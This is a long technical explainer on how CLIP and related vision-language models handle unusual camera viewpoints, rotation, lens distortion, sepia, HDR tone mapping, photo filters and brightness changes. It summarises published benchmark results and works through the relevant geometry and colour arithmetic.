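An average over the usual test sets mixes one test of viewpoint with several that have nothing to do with photography. Averaging over the corruptions in ImageNet-C has a similar effect, because a model's strong results on snow can hide its weak results on defocus.

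None of these sets has a condition labelled HDR, sepia or tilt-shift. The "tilt" in ImageNet-P tips the picture slightly and is unrelated to the miniature effect. The closest matches are two more specialised sets, ImageNet-Instagram for photo-app filters and ImageNet-ES for real camera settings.

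## Unusual camera viewpoints

Four numbers describe a camera's viewpoint relative to an object. Azimuth is the angle around the object, which changes as someone walks around a parked car. Elevation is the angle above or below the object. The camera is level with the object at 0° and looks straight down at 90°. Roll is the camera's sideways tilt, so a roll of 180° turns the picture upside down. Distance determines how large the object appears.

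| Change | What it does to the picture | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Azimuth | Hides one side, shows another and makes flat surfaces look narrower | A painting seen from beside the wall |
| Elevation | Hides the sides and changes the outline | A mug from above, which is a circle with a small bump |
| Roll | Rearranges the picture but hides nothing | An upside-down chair |
| Distance | Removes detail and adds background | A car on the far side of a field |

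Foreshortening makes a flat surface look narrower as it turns away from the camera. At an angle of $\theta$, the surface appears about $\cos\theta$ times as wide as it does from the front. If a painting fills the 224-pixel width of a CLIP model's input, turning it by 5° from the front narrows it by less than one pixel, while turning it from 80° to 85° removes about half of its remaining width, from 39 pixels to 20. At 85°, the whole painting is narrower than one patch in a ViT-B/32 encoder, which uses patches 32 pixels wide. At 90°, only the edge of the frame is visible.

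Some tests change the viewpoint by moving the camera, and others by turning the object. Both methods show the same sides of the object, but turning the object leaves the background where it was and changes how the light falls on the object.

### Stable, rare and accidental views

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, measured how much a small camera movement changes the embeddings of nine image models, including CLIP and SigLIP. Their instability score for a view $v$ is

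$$
\text{ins}_f(v)=\frac{1}{|N(v,r)|}\sum_{u\in N(v,r)}\Big(1-\cos\big(f(v),f(u)\big)\Big)
$$

where $f(v)$ is the embedding of the picture taken from $v$, and $N(v,r)$ is the set of views within a distance $r$ of $v$, counting both position and angle. The bracket is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point the same way. The score is therefore the average distance between a view's embedding and those of its neighbours.

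In an invented example, each view of a painting has one neighbouring view on each side. The front view's similarities to its neighbours are 0.99 and 0.98, so its score is 0.015. The edge-on view's similarities are 0.82 and 0.80, so its score is 0.19.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues call a view unstable if its score is above the 97th percentile for a given model and dataset, so about 3% of views are unstable for every model, however robust it is. They then split the unstable views into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar embeddings together.

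One group was more tightly packed, and its sample pictures mostly showed accidental viewpoints, which hide the object's three-dimensional structure. The group is probably tight because edge-on objects all look like thin strips. The researchers call the views in the other group "out-of-distribution", meaning rare in the training images. In their examples, a side table has no unstable views, a painting has two accidental ones, and a high-backed cushion has an out-of-distribution one.

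The method doesn't count how often each angle occurs in the training images, so calling a view "rare" is an interpretation based on how the pictures look. The set of rare views also varied across the nine models. Of the views classed as rare by at least one model in a pair, an average of only 12% were classed as rare by both. For accidental views, the average was 52%, which makes sense because the geometry is the same for every model.

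The sorting is also less reliable for CLIP than for the other eight models. CLIP's groups matched a person's labels for 1,000 accidental and 1,000 other views 68.8% of the time. DINO, a model trained on images without captions, had the highest agreement, at 88.2%.

A model can get a low score and still fail to recognise the object. A table seen from directly above may look much the same after the camera moves 5°, so CLIP could give it a stable embedding and a consistently wrong label.

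### CLIP's accuracy on each kind of view

Michalkiewicz and colleagues used two collections of objects. Amazon-Berkeley Objects (ABO) contains 3D models of household products, and the study used 72 renderings of each of 8,200 objects, one for every 5° of azimuth. Common Objects in 3D (CO3D) contains frames from real videos, for which crowd workers filmed all the way around an object. The zero-shot results for CLIP ViT-B/32 were:

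| View | ABO, top 1 | ABO, top 5 | CO3D, top 1 | CO3D, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 40.2% | 68.7% | 78.6% | 93.8% |
| Rare | 22.5% | 42.6% | 68.5% | 90.5% |
| Accidental | 0.8% | 3.0% | 48.4% | 75.5% |

"Top 5" counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels. The researchers consider this the fairer measure for ABO because its categories overlap, but prefer top 1 for CO3D, whose categories are distinct.

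On rare views, CLIP loses 26 points on the renderings but only 10 on the real photographs from CO3D. CO3D may be easier because people filming around an object seldom film it from directly above or below. But its unstable views also include frames with blur, upside-down objects and things blocking the camera, so viewpoint doesn't account for all of the 10 points.

For accidental views in ABO, CLIP's top five guesses included the right category 3.0% of the time, which is worse than the 4.9% expected from picking five of the dataset's 103 categories at random (assuming that CLIP chose among all 103). A result below chance suggests that these pictures systematically resemble other classes. Michalkiewicz and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures using CLIP's image encoder. It described a dresser shown from an accidental viewpoint as a book, and a mattress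 shown from a rare viewpoint as a computer.

Accidental views are hard to classify partly because the image can lack the information needed to identify the object. Seen exactly edge-on, a painting, a mirror and a whiteboard can all appear as the same thin strip. If two classes produce identical pixels, any classifier must give both the same label and get at least one wrong. More training could teach the classifier which class is more common, but the image still wouldn't show which object was photographed.

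Michalkiewicz and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a single layer that learns to predict the category from the model's frozen embeddings, on 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest. With CLIP's embeddings, the probe got 63.2% of the accidental ABO views right, compared with 0.8% for zero-shot classification. The picture is therefore not the only limit on zero-shot accuracy, because the embedding retains some information about the category that comparison with text prompts doesn't recover.

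This doesn't show that the probe can recognise a painting from its edge, because if most of the thin strips in ABO are wall art, the probe can learn to label every strip "wall art". With embeddings from ConvNeXt, an image classifier, the probe reached 79.3%, so CLIP seems to lose some information from the picture. However, the ConvNeXt model tested was very large, with 847 million parameters, so its size may explain part of the difference.

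These comparisons are unpaired. The three groups contain different mixtures of objects because flat objects have more accidental views than round ones, and some objects may be harder to name from any angle. CLIP's own embeddings also determined which views counted as unstable. The table shows that unstable embeddings and wrong labels are associated, but not how much less accurately CLIP labels a given object when the camera moves.

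### Pose compared with the colour of the light

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, controlled the object much more closely. They placed 3D models of 54 kinds of object, 50 of each kind, in front of photographs of places such as streets and meadows. Every object had a "canonical" setting, with a standard pose, size, position, background and light colour. They then changed one factor at a time, using 25 pictures for the background and 101 evenly spaced values for each of the other factors.

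They tested two CLIP models zero-shot with the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name:

| What varies | CLIP trained on LAION-2B | OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (canonical setting) | 31.9% | 30.1% |
| Light colour | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| Background | 26.8% | 23.6% |
| Size | 18.2% | 18.4% |
| Pose | 15.9% | 16.0% |

Varying the pose halved the LAION-2B model's accuracy, but varying the colour of the light did not change it. OpenAI's model shows nearly the same pattern, although it learned from a different, smaller set of captioned images. The result for coloured light is only indirect evidence about effects such as sepia, because those are edits to the image rather than changes in lighting.

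Both models misclassify about two-thirds of the pictures even in the canonical setting. Other prompts gave similar results, so the wording is probably not the cause. Low initial accuracy can hide the effect of a change, because a picture that is already misclassified can't add to the accuracy drop. It also makes the result less informative about ordinary photographs, which CLIP recognises much more often.

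A second test by Ibrahim and colleagues largely removes the first concern. With a linear layer trained on canonical pictures, OpenAI's CLIP classified 72.2% of new objects correctly. Varying the pose lowered this by 42.4 points, while varying the light colour lowered it by 2.7. Pose therefore still matters far more than light colour when CLIP starts from a much higher accuracy. The large pose drop isn't peculiar to CLIP, since the 11 models in the study lost 42.0 points on average.

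Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesise that models handle changes better when a program can imitate them by altering pixels. Shifting a picture's colours approximates coloured light, and sliding the picture sideways approximates a new position, but no filter can show an object from a different side. Light colour and position had the smallest effects in the study, which fits this explanation.

### The average view and the best view

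Robots often see objects from whatever angle they approach. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition*, therefore tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on objects seen from many angles before building a robot agent that moves to a better view. They rendered each 3D model in ShapeNet, which covers 55 categories, from a grid of 12 azimuths and 12 elevations, 30° apart. All the models in a category face the same way, so each position in the grid shows the same side of every chair or bottle.

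CLIP's accuracy, averaged over all views and categories, was 23.8%. Fan and colleagues then found the grid position with the highest accuracy in each category. Accuracy at these best positions was 40.1 points higher on average, or about 64%.

Another test used Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, to photograph 4,659 objects in 145 scenes. The camera moved around each object in 30° steps at a constant height, and furniture sometimes blocked part of the view. Accuracy was 26.8% for a randomly chosen view of each object and 40.2 points higher for the best view.

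The two gaps are almost the same size, but the ShapeNet gap is stronger evidence. In Habitat, an object counts as recognised from its best view if any of up to 12 pictures gets the right label, and about 67% of objects met that standard. If each picture had an independent 26.8% chance of being right, whatever the angle, at least one would be right for 71% of objects with four pictures and 98% with 12. Picking the best picture afterwards would therefore create a large gap even if no angle were better than another. In ShapeNet, the accuracy at each grid position is an average over all the objects in a category, so a lucky answer for one object has little effect.

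Both baselines are low, and viewpoint is only part of the reason. ShapeNet objects are computer models, and CLIP's accuracy was low even on the canonical renderings in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. The grid also gives equal weight to all 144 views, including views from below that few people would photograph. It probably includes upside-down views too, because twelve elevation steps of 30° make a full circle. In Habitat, the target may be up to three metres away, small in the picture and partly hidden. The 40-point gaps show that CLIP's accuracy depends strongly on the angle in these settings, but they don't measure how much accuracy it loses on a holiday photograph taken from an unusual angle.

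Fan and colleagues also covered parts of the ShapeNet pictures with square patches a third as wide as the picture. Average accuracy fell by 3.1 points when 20% of the views had a patch, 4.0 points at 35% and 5.0 points at 50%. These averages include the views without a patch, so the loss on the covered pictures was larger, about 10 to 15 points. That is still much less than the gap between the average view and the best one, although real furniture can hide more of an object than these patches did.

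### Searching for the worst viewpoints

An average over all angles is a poor measure of how badly CLIP can fail. ViewFool, a method published in 2022, searches for the camera positions at which a classifier does worst. Ruan and colleagues describe it as a form of adversarial attack that changes the camera's position instead of the pixels.

The method starts with ordinary pictures of an object from several sides. From these it builds a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that can produce a picture of the object from positions where nobody took a photograph. It then searches for a range of camera positions that make the classifier's loss as high as possible. If $p$ is a probability distribution over viewpoints, $R(v)$ the picture from viewpoint $v$, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss of the classifier $f$, the core of the search is

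$$
\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[L\big(f(R(v)),\,y\big)\big]
$$

Searching for a distribution gives a region of viewpoints from which the model often fails, instead of a single viewpoint. This is more useful in practice because a real camera will almost never be in exactly the position that the search found.

ImageNet-V consists of pictures from viewpoints that ViewFool found, and ImageNet-V+ is a larger set of the same kind. Both measure accuracy near the worst viewpoints, so they don't measure how often CLIP will fail on ordinary photographs. ObjectNet's staged photographs are closer to an everyday test, because nobody chose their angles by checking which ones a classifier got wrong, but their backgrounds also vary.

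Ruan and colleagues tested several CLIP models on both ImageNet-V sets and on OOD-CV, whose real photographs include a separate group with unusual poses. These are their zero-shot results for models with a ViT-L/14 image encoder:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V | ImageNet-V+ | OOD-CV | OOD-CV, pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 75.4% | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.9% | 47.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 75.2% | 65.7% | 53.2% | 54.5% | 52.4% |
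| EVA-CLIP | 79.6% | 71.5% | 61.1% | 54.7% | 54.4% |
| MetaCLIP | 79.1% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 56.6% | 58.9% |

OpenAI's CLIP scores 30 points lower on ImageNet-V+ than on ImageNet, and MetaCLIP scores 13 points lower. Smaller models do worse. The ViT-B/32 version of OpenAI's CLIP drops from 63.3% on ImageNet to 27.5% on ImageNet-V+. Both ImageNet-V sets consist of synthetic pictures of different objects, so some of each gap may come from the rendering.

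The drops are smaller on the real photographs in OOD-CV. On unusual poses, these four models score at most 5 points below the comparison score, and MetaCLIP scores slightly above it. Photographers choose even their unusual angles so that people can tell what the object is, whereas nothing in ViewFool rules out views that no one could interpret. ImageNet-V may therefore include some accidental views, in the sense used above, on which no model could do well.

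Like ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V could make CLIP look better than it is if its viewpoints were found using a different classifier. Models agree little on rare views, which suggests that different views are difficult for different models, so finding CLIP's worst viewpoints would take a search that uses CLIP's loss. Ruan and colleagues instead use difficult viewpoints to train models that are less sensitive to them.

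### Viewpoint errors that look like background errors

Photographs taken from unusual angles often have unusual backgrounds too, so an error caused by one can be wrongly attributed to the other. *Concept Regions Matter*, by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, gives an example from CounterAnimals, a benchmark meant to show how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. It sorts animal photographs with different backgrounds into an "easy" and a "hard" group according to CLIP's accuracy. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassifies 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. This difference is attributed to the background, but the animals' poses can also differ between the groups, as they do for flamingos.

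To separate the causes, Agarwal and colleagues determined which parts of a picture led to CLIP's answer:

1. They group the image patches into clusters with similar embeddings, so that one cluster might cover a bird and another the water around it.
2. They stop the encoder from using one cluster at a time and measure how far the picture's similarity to the predicted label falls. A large fall means that the cluster was important.
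3. They compare the important regions with an outline of the object. If the regions lie mostly outside it, they count the error as background-driven.
4. For the other errors, GPT-4o judges whether the predicted class looks similar to the right one.

The background caused only about 6% of CLIP's errors in the easy group and 7% in the hard group. Most of the additional errors in the hard group therefore had another cause, most commonly confusion between similar animals.

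Agarwal and colleagues then built a test called COVAR, which changes one factor at a time. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object against 20 new backgrounds. From each of the resulting 33,000 pictures they made 11 versions: two with a new viewpoint, four with a smaller object, two mirrored (one left to right, one top to bottom), one cropped, one shifted and one rotated.

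For each test, they report a model's accuracy and the share of its errors that were background-driven or due to a similar class. Multiplying these shares by the error rate shows what happens to 100 pictures. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, the rounded figures are:

| Out of 100 pictures | New background | Also a new viewpoint | Also a smaller object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 26 | 25 |
| Wrong because of the background | 7 | 12 | 25 |
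| Confused with a similar class | 21 | 23 | 18 |
| Other errors on the object itself | 19 | 38 | 32 |

Changing the viewpoint lowers CLIP's accuracy about as much as shrinking the object does, but for different reasons. When the object shrinks, about two-thirds of the additional errors come from the background. In one example, CLIP labels an elephant on a railway track as a freight car. When the viewpoint changes, only about a fifth of the additional errors come from the background. In most of the rest, CLIP uses the right part of the picture but chooses a class that doesn't normally resemble the object.

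Agarwal and colleagues write in one place that new viewpoints raise the proportion of errors caused by the background, and in another that the proportion remains stable. In their figures, the size of the increase depends on the model. The proportion rises only slightly, from 15.6% to 16.8%, for the model in the table, but from 19.8% to 25.4% for a version of SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 successor to SigLIP.

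The test has two weaknesses that particularly affect the viewpoint results. First, the generative model Zero123++ produced the new viewpoints from a single picture, so it had to invent the sides that the picture didn't show. If it drew them badly, CLIP may have failed because of the drawing rather than the angle. Second, GPT-4o compared only the names of the two classes, so a mattress and a laptop count as dissimilar even if they look alike from a particular angle. The last row of the table probably includes many such lookalikes.

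### Rotated pictures and newer encoders

COVAR also shows whether newer CLIP-style models have become less sensitive to viewpoint. Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 image encoders, from OpenAI's original models to SigLIP 2. In the rotation test, they turned each picture by a random angle of up to 45° in either direction and used an image generator to fill in the empty corners. Some of the results are:

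| Encoder | New background | Rotated | Flipped top to bottom | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 30.1% | 26.8% | 21.8% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 57.6% | 53.1% | 49.5% | 27.3% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 56.5% | 45.7% | 34.2% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 at 512 pixels | 64.9% | 60.6% | 49.3% | 30.5% |
| DFN-5B, ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels | 65.2% | 61.7% | 55.0% | 36.7% |

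Rotation lowers the accuracy of OpenAI's smallest model by 18 points, but that of SigLIP 2 and DFN-5B by only about 4. Patch size seems to matter, because the SigLIP 2 version with 32-pixel patches loses 13 points, although it also takes a smaller input than the version in the table.

Flipping a picture from top to bottom is the same as turning it upside down and then mirroring it left to right. Mirroring alone makes almost no difference to these models, so the flip approximates an upside-down photograph well. It still lowers the score of every encoder in the table, by 8 to 21 points.

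New viewpoints show no comparable improvement. All 18 encoders lose 26 to 34 points, and the SigLIP 2 model in the table loses the most. DFN-5B has the highest accuracy from new viewpoints mainly because it started higher. The similar losses may partly reflect the generated pictures, since a badly drawn object would be hard for every model. But the contrast with rotation makes sense, because rotation keeps the whole visible surface in the picture while a new viewpoint replaces part of it.

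### Aerial views and lens distortion

An aerial photograph combines three of the changes above. The camera looks straight down, the object is small, and the picture has no natural "up". COVAR's results for small objects suggest that CLIP will often label such pictures by their surroundings, for example calling a boat a harbour. Its rotation results suggest that the lack of an "up" affects newer encoders less, at least for small angles.

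Top-down views seem difficult even for recent models trained without captions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) rendered ShapeNet objects in a game engine from the front, back, left, right and top, and varied the material, lighting, background and fog. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 were much more robust on these images than a standard ResNet-50, but top-down views remained a common source of errors. These results apply to zero-shot CLIP only by analogy, because the thesis scores models with classification layers, linear probes and nearest neighbours, not text prompts.

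A good score on labelling satellite pictures with scenes such as "airport" is weak evidence that a model can recognise everyday objects, such as cars, in drone photographs. Web captions often describe airports and farmland in aerial pictures, whereas most captioned pictures of cars probably show them from the ground.

None of the tests in this section changes the lens, so their bearing on fisheye and wide-angle photographs is indirect. The geometry at least shows what such a test would have to separate. Let $\theta$ be the angle between an object and the centre of the view, $f$ the focal length, and $r$ the object's distance from the centre of the picture. An ordinary wide-angle lens and a common type of fisheye lens follow

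$$
r_{\text{wide}} = f\tan\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{fisheye}} = f\theta
$$

The wide-angle lens keeps straight lines straight but stretches objects near the edge. A ball 45° from the centre looks about 41% longer than it is wide. The fisheye lens bends straight lines but squashes the same ball by only about 10%. Both effects are small near the centre.

Lens distortion, like rotation, moves the visible parts of an object without hiding any. Current encoders may therefore handle it better than a new viewpoint, especially if the object is in the centre and preprocessing crops away the edges. But distortion, unlike rotation, changes an object's proportions, so the comparison could overstate how well encoders handle it.

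Photographers also tend to use these lenses close to their subject. A dog photographed from 20 centimetres appears to have a huge nose and hardly any body because of the camera's distance, not because of the lens. A fair test would therefore keep the camera in the same position and change only the lens.

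## Sepia, HDR and other changes of colour and tone

Sepia toning, HDR processing and photo filters change only the pixel values and leave every object where it was, whereas a new camera angle replaces part of what a picture shows. These edits should be easier for a model to handle if Ibrahim and colleagues are right that models are most robust to changes a program can imitate by altering pixels. In their tests, varying the colour of the light lowered CLIP's accuracy by less than 2 points.

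### What sepia keeps of a picture

Software usually makes a sepia picture by replacing each pixel's red, green and blue values with three weighted sums of them. The usual weights are

$$
\begin{pmatrix}R'\\G'\\B'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.393&0.769&0.189\\0.349&0.686&0.168\\0.272&0.534&0.131\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}R\\G\\B\end{pmatrix}
$$

and any result above 255, the largest value a pixel can hold, becomes 255.

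Sepia turns a leaf-green pixel, (100, 150, 50), light brown. The first row of the matrix gives 39.3 + 115.35 + 9.45, or about 164, and the other two rows give 146 and 114.

The three rows are almost proportional. The weights in the second row are about 0.89 times those in the first, and the weights in the third are about 0.69 times those in the first. Unless a value hits the limit of 255, the output is therefore close to $(R',\ 0.89R',\ 0.69R')$, a single number shown in a fixed brown tint. An orange-red pixel, (220, 90, 45), becomes (164, 146, 114), the same colour as the green pixel after toning.

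That single number is roughly the pixel's brightness. The weights in the first row, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.29, 0.57 and 0.14, close to the 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11 in the usual greyscale formula. A sepia picture is thus nearly a greyscale picture with a tint, so greyscale results are the best substitute for missing sepia results.

The match isn't perfect, because sepia also brightens the picture. A mid-grey of 128 becomes (173, 154, 120). Every grey above 188 gets a red value of 255, and white turns pale yellow, so bright areas such as clouds lose some of their contrast.

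Sepia should therefore make it harder to tell a lemon from a lime, or two birds that differ mainly in the colour of their feathers. Mugs, bicycles and elephants keep their outlines, shading and texture, so they should be nearly as easy to recognise as before. Some objects may also become harder to recognise because their surroundings, such as green grass or blue water, lose their usual colour. These are inferences from the arithmetic, since there appears to be no published zero-shot test of CLIP on sepia pictures.

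*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder on 37 classes of fruit, then on a separate collection of the same fruit in unusual colours. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 51.3%. A yellow aubergine, for example, made the model more likely to predict yellow things such as lemons. Better prompts, built from attributes found in unlabelled images, raised accuracy on the unusual colours only to 55.1%.

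Sepia would probably harm recognition less than this, even for fruit. Yellow skin makes an aubergine look more like a lemon, while sepia turns both the same brown. The two collections may also differ in ways other than colour.

Sepia's brown tint may itself bias recognition, though. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP's colour naming on 440,000 artificial pictures of a simple shape on a plain background. CLIP favoured chromatic names, such as red or blue, over black, grey and white. If the same bias applies to photographs, CLIP may treat sepia's brown as the object's own colour and so favour classes that really are brown.

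Removing the colour also shifts the embedding. Asperti compared paintings with their greyscale versions and found an average cosine similarity of 0.90 for AI-generated paintings and 0.89 for human-made ones. He considers this shift relatively small, but it is large compared with the margins that decide a zero-shot label. Two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.90 lie 0.45 apart, while the margins in OpenAI's sample runs were about 0.02 and 0.055. Only accuracy tests can show whether such a shift changes the predicted label.

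### Three meanings of HDR

Photographers use "HDR" to mean a way of capturing a scene, a way of displaying it, or a visual style. Only the second and third can appear in the images given to CLIP.

**Capture.** Merging several exposures gives a file that records both the shadows and the sky, but CLIP's standard preprocessing expects an ordinary picture.

**Tone mapping.** Ravuri, Sureddi and colleagues (2020), in *Deep No-reference Tone Mapped Image Quality Assessment*, point out that compressing the range for a screen introduces distortions of its own, which can make the picture unpleasant to look at. One of the simplest formulas, which *GC-ART* (2026) credits to Reinhard and colleagues, is

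$$
L_d=\frac{L}{1+L}
$$

where $L$ is the brightness in the scene and $L_d$ the brightness on the screen, from 0 to 1. The last column below shows what happens to a detail that is 10% brighter than its surroundings.

| Scene brightness $L$ | Screen brightness $L_d$ | The 10% difference becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9.0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.8% |

The formula compresses a range of 100 to 1 into a range of 10 to 1. Shadows keep almost all their contrast, but the texture of a bright cloud nearly vanishes. *GC-ART* also lists a logarithmic method and the "filmic" curves that video games use. These reduce contrast differently, so two tone-mapped versions of the same scene can look quite different.

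This formula is global, so it treats equally bright pixels alike wherever they are. Local methods also use the surrounding pixels. One replaces $1+L$ with $1+V$, where $V$ is the average brightness around the pixel. A cloud detail with a brightness of 11 in an area that averages 10 then gets 11/11 = 1.00, while its surroundings get 10/11 = 0.91, which keeps the full 10% difference.

The drawback is that halos appear at strong edges. Suppose a roof with a brightness of 0.1 meets a sky with a brightness of 10. Far from the edge, the roof's output brightness is 0.09 and the sky's is 0.91. Right at the edge, the neighbourhood contains half of each and $V$ is about 5, so the roof drops to 0.02 and the sky rises above 1 and becomes pure white. This creates a dark line along the roof and a glow above it. Better methods avoid this by using smaller neighbourhoods near edges.

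The HDR look combines strong local contrast, saturated colours and visible halos. These are side effects of HDR processing that some photographers like and exaggerate. A single photograph with an HDR-look filter contains no more of the scene's brightness range than the original.

Moderate tone mapping may even help a classifier. *ISP4ML* (2019), a study of how in-camera processing affects image classifiers, found that tone mapping was important for high accuracy. In simulated raw sensor data, most values lie close to black. Local histogram equalisation, which spreads the values in each area over the available range, made their distribution much more like that of ordinary photographs. These classifiers weren't CLIP models, but the reasoning should carry over, because CLIP was also trained on finished photographs. A restrained HDR picture is probably close to those photographs. The stronger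 effect known as the HDR look is further from them, and no zero-shot test of CLIP seems to isolate it.

### Twenty Instagram filters

The most thorough test of photo filters is older than CLIP. In *Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) applied each of 20 of Instagram's 40 filters to every ImageNet picture. In the resulting dataset, ImageNet-Instagram, each filtered picture can be compared with its original. A typical filter combines several edits, such as a tone curve and a colour tint. Amaro brightens the centre and darkens the border, 1977 and Hefe adjust the contrast slightly, and Gotham and Willow remove colour.

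The two main models were ResNet-50 and its variant IBN. Some of IBN's layers rescale the features of each picture separately, which removes part of the effect of overall colour and contrast. Neither model was trained on filtered pictures.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | IBN |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 76.1% | 77.4% |
| All 20 filters | 67.2% | 69.6% |
| The ten filters hardest for ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 65.2% |
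| The other ten (calculated from the rows above) | 72.0% | 73.9% |

Both models lose 8 to 9 points of accuracy on average, but the loss varies greatly between filters. Toaster lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.0 points, to about 47%, and Gotham lowers it by 21.1. The 1977 filter lowers accuracy by about 5 points, which surprised Wu and colleagues because it hardly changes the colours. Gotham's result doesn't show the effect of greyscale alone, because a filter that removes colour may also change the contrast and brightness.

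Wu and colleagues also measured how far each filter moved the network's internal features. For every feature channel in the last block of the network, they compared its distribution over the original pictures with its distribution over the filtered ones. The measure comes from the paper that introduced IBN. If a channel has mean $\mu_A$ and variance $\sigma_A^2$ on the originals, and $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$ on the filtered pictures, its divergence is

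$$
D=\frac{\sigma_A^2+(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}{2\sigma_B^2}+\frac{\sigma_B^2+(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}{2\sigma_A^2}-1
$$

This is 0 if the filter changes neither the mean nor the variance, and 1 if it moves the mean by one standard deviation and leaves the variance alone. A filter's score is the average over all channels. Accuracy was low for filters with high scores, including Toaster, Gotham and Lord Kelvin. That fits the idea that filters cause errors by shifting the network's features, but a correlation across 20 filters doesn't prove it. The measure also compares whole collections of pictures, so it can't show which individual pictures the network will get wrong.

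A further experiment shows that the filters destroy very little of the information needed to name the object. After more training on filtered pictures, a single ResNet-50 reached 74.5% across all 20 filters. Twenty separate copies, each trained on one filter, averaged 75.6%, only half a point below the original network's accuracy on unfiltered pictures. Nearly all of the original 9-point loss therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with the filters. (Wu and colleagues also built a small add-on, the "de-stylisation" module, that recovers part of the loss without retraining the whole network.)

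There appears to be no zero-shot result for a CLIP-style model on ImageNet-Instagram, and the large robustness studies of CLIP don't include the dataset. There are reasons to expect a smaller drop than ResNet-50's. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models do better on photographs with unusual colours than their overall accuracy predicts, and CLIP was trained on web pictures, some of which people had already edited with filters. But we can't tell from a 2019 ResNet-50 result how much smaller the drop would be, or whether Toaster would still be the hardest filter.

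### Brightness and contrast

For brightness and contrast, there is direct evidence. Wang and colleagues, whose comparison of CLIP with supervised models appears above, also report accuracy for each filter in ImageNet-C, averaged over its five strengths:

| Image encoder | Training | Unchanged | Brightness | Contrast | All 15 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 76.1% | 68.0% | 39.1% | 39.2% |
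| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.9% | 50.4% | 32.9% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | Supervised | 78.7% | 67.8% | 59.7% | 50.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 63.4% | 57.6% | 45.2% | 40.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 84.2% | 78.2% | 55.7% | 60.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 68.4% | 62.3% | 47.9% | 43.9% |

(The 68.4% for CLIP ViT-B/16 is slightly higher than the 66.9% that Wang and colleagues give in their main results.)

Of the 15 filters, the brightness filter harms all three CLIP models least, lowering their accuracy by 6 to 10 points. CLIP ViT-B/16 loses almost exactly as much as the supervised ViT-B/16. Low contrast lowers the CLIP models' accuracy by 18 to 27 points, which is still less than their average loss across the filters. The supervised models lose more, between 19 and 37 points, but remain more accurate than CLIP.

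Small changes in brightness also alter the labels of two CLIP models more often than those of their supervised counterparts. In ImageNet-P, a picture changes gradually, and the score measures how often the model's label changes from one step to the next, relative to a score of 100 for AlexNet. For brightness, CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 80 and its supervised counterpart 48. With ResNet-50 encoders, the scores are 149 and 62, so this CLIP model changes its label more often than AlexNet does. CLIP's lower accuracy probably explains part of the difference, since a model is more likely to change its label when two classes are almost tied. Someone sorting an album with CLIP could find that a slight brightness adjustment changes some labels, even though overall accuracy stays about the same.

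Neither ImageNet-C nor ImageNet-P, as Wang and colleagues use them, contains a saturation or greyscale filter. The best recent evidence on those effects comes from models that answer questions about pictures.

### Tone and geometry in newer models

These vision-language models pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, which writes the answer. The encoder is often a relative of CLIP, such as the version of SigLIP used in Gemma 3. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that such models are fairly robust to many common corruptions, so it concentrates on noise, blur and snow, which affect them more.

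*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested a much wider range of changes, 49 in all. Seven are on-off edits, such as greyscale, and the other 42 come in three strengths, making 133 settings. The main results cover nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, most of which require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a harder set based on academic subjects.

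These are the average accuracy drops for the on-off edits:

| Edit | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Autocontrast (stretches the values to the full range) | 0.0 points | −0.2 points |
| Greyscale | 3.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Histogram equalisation | 3.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Flipped left to right | 6.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Inverted colours, like a photographic negative | 10.1 points | 1.4 points |
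| Flipped top to bottom | 10.3 points | 4.2 points |

The MMMU-Pro figures are a weak measure of vision, because the models lose only 12 points there without a picture, compared with 47 on MMBench.

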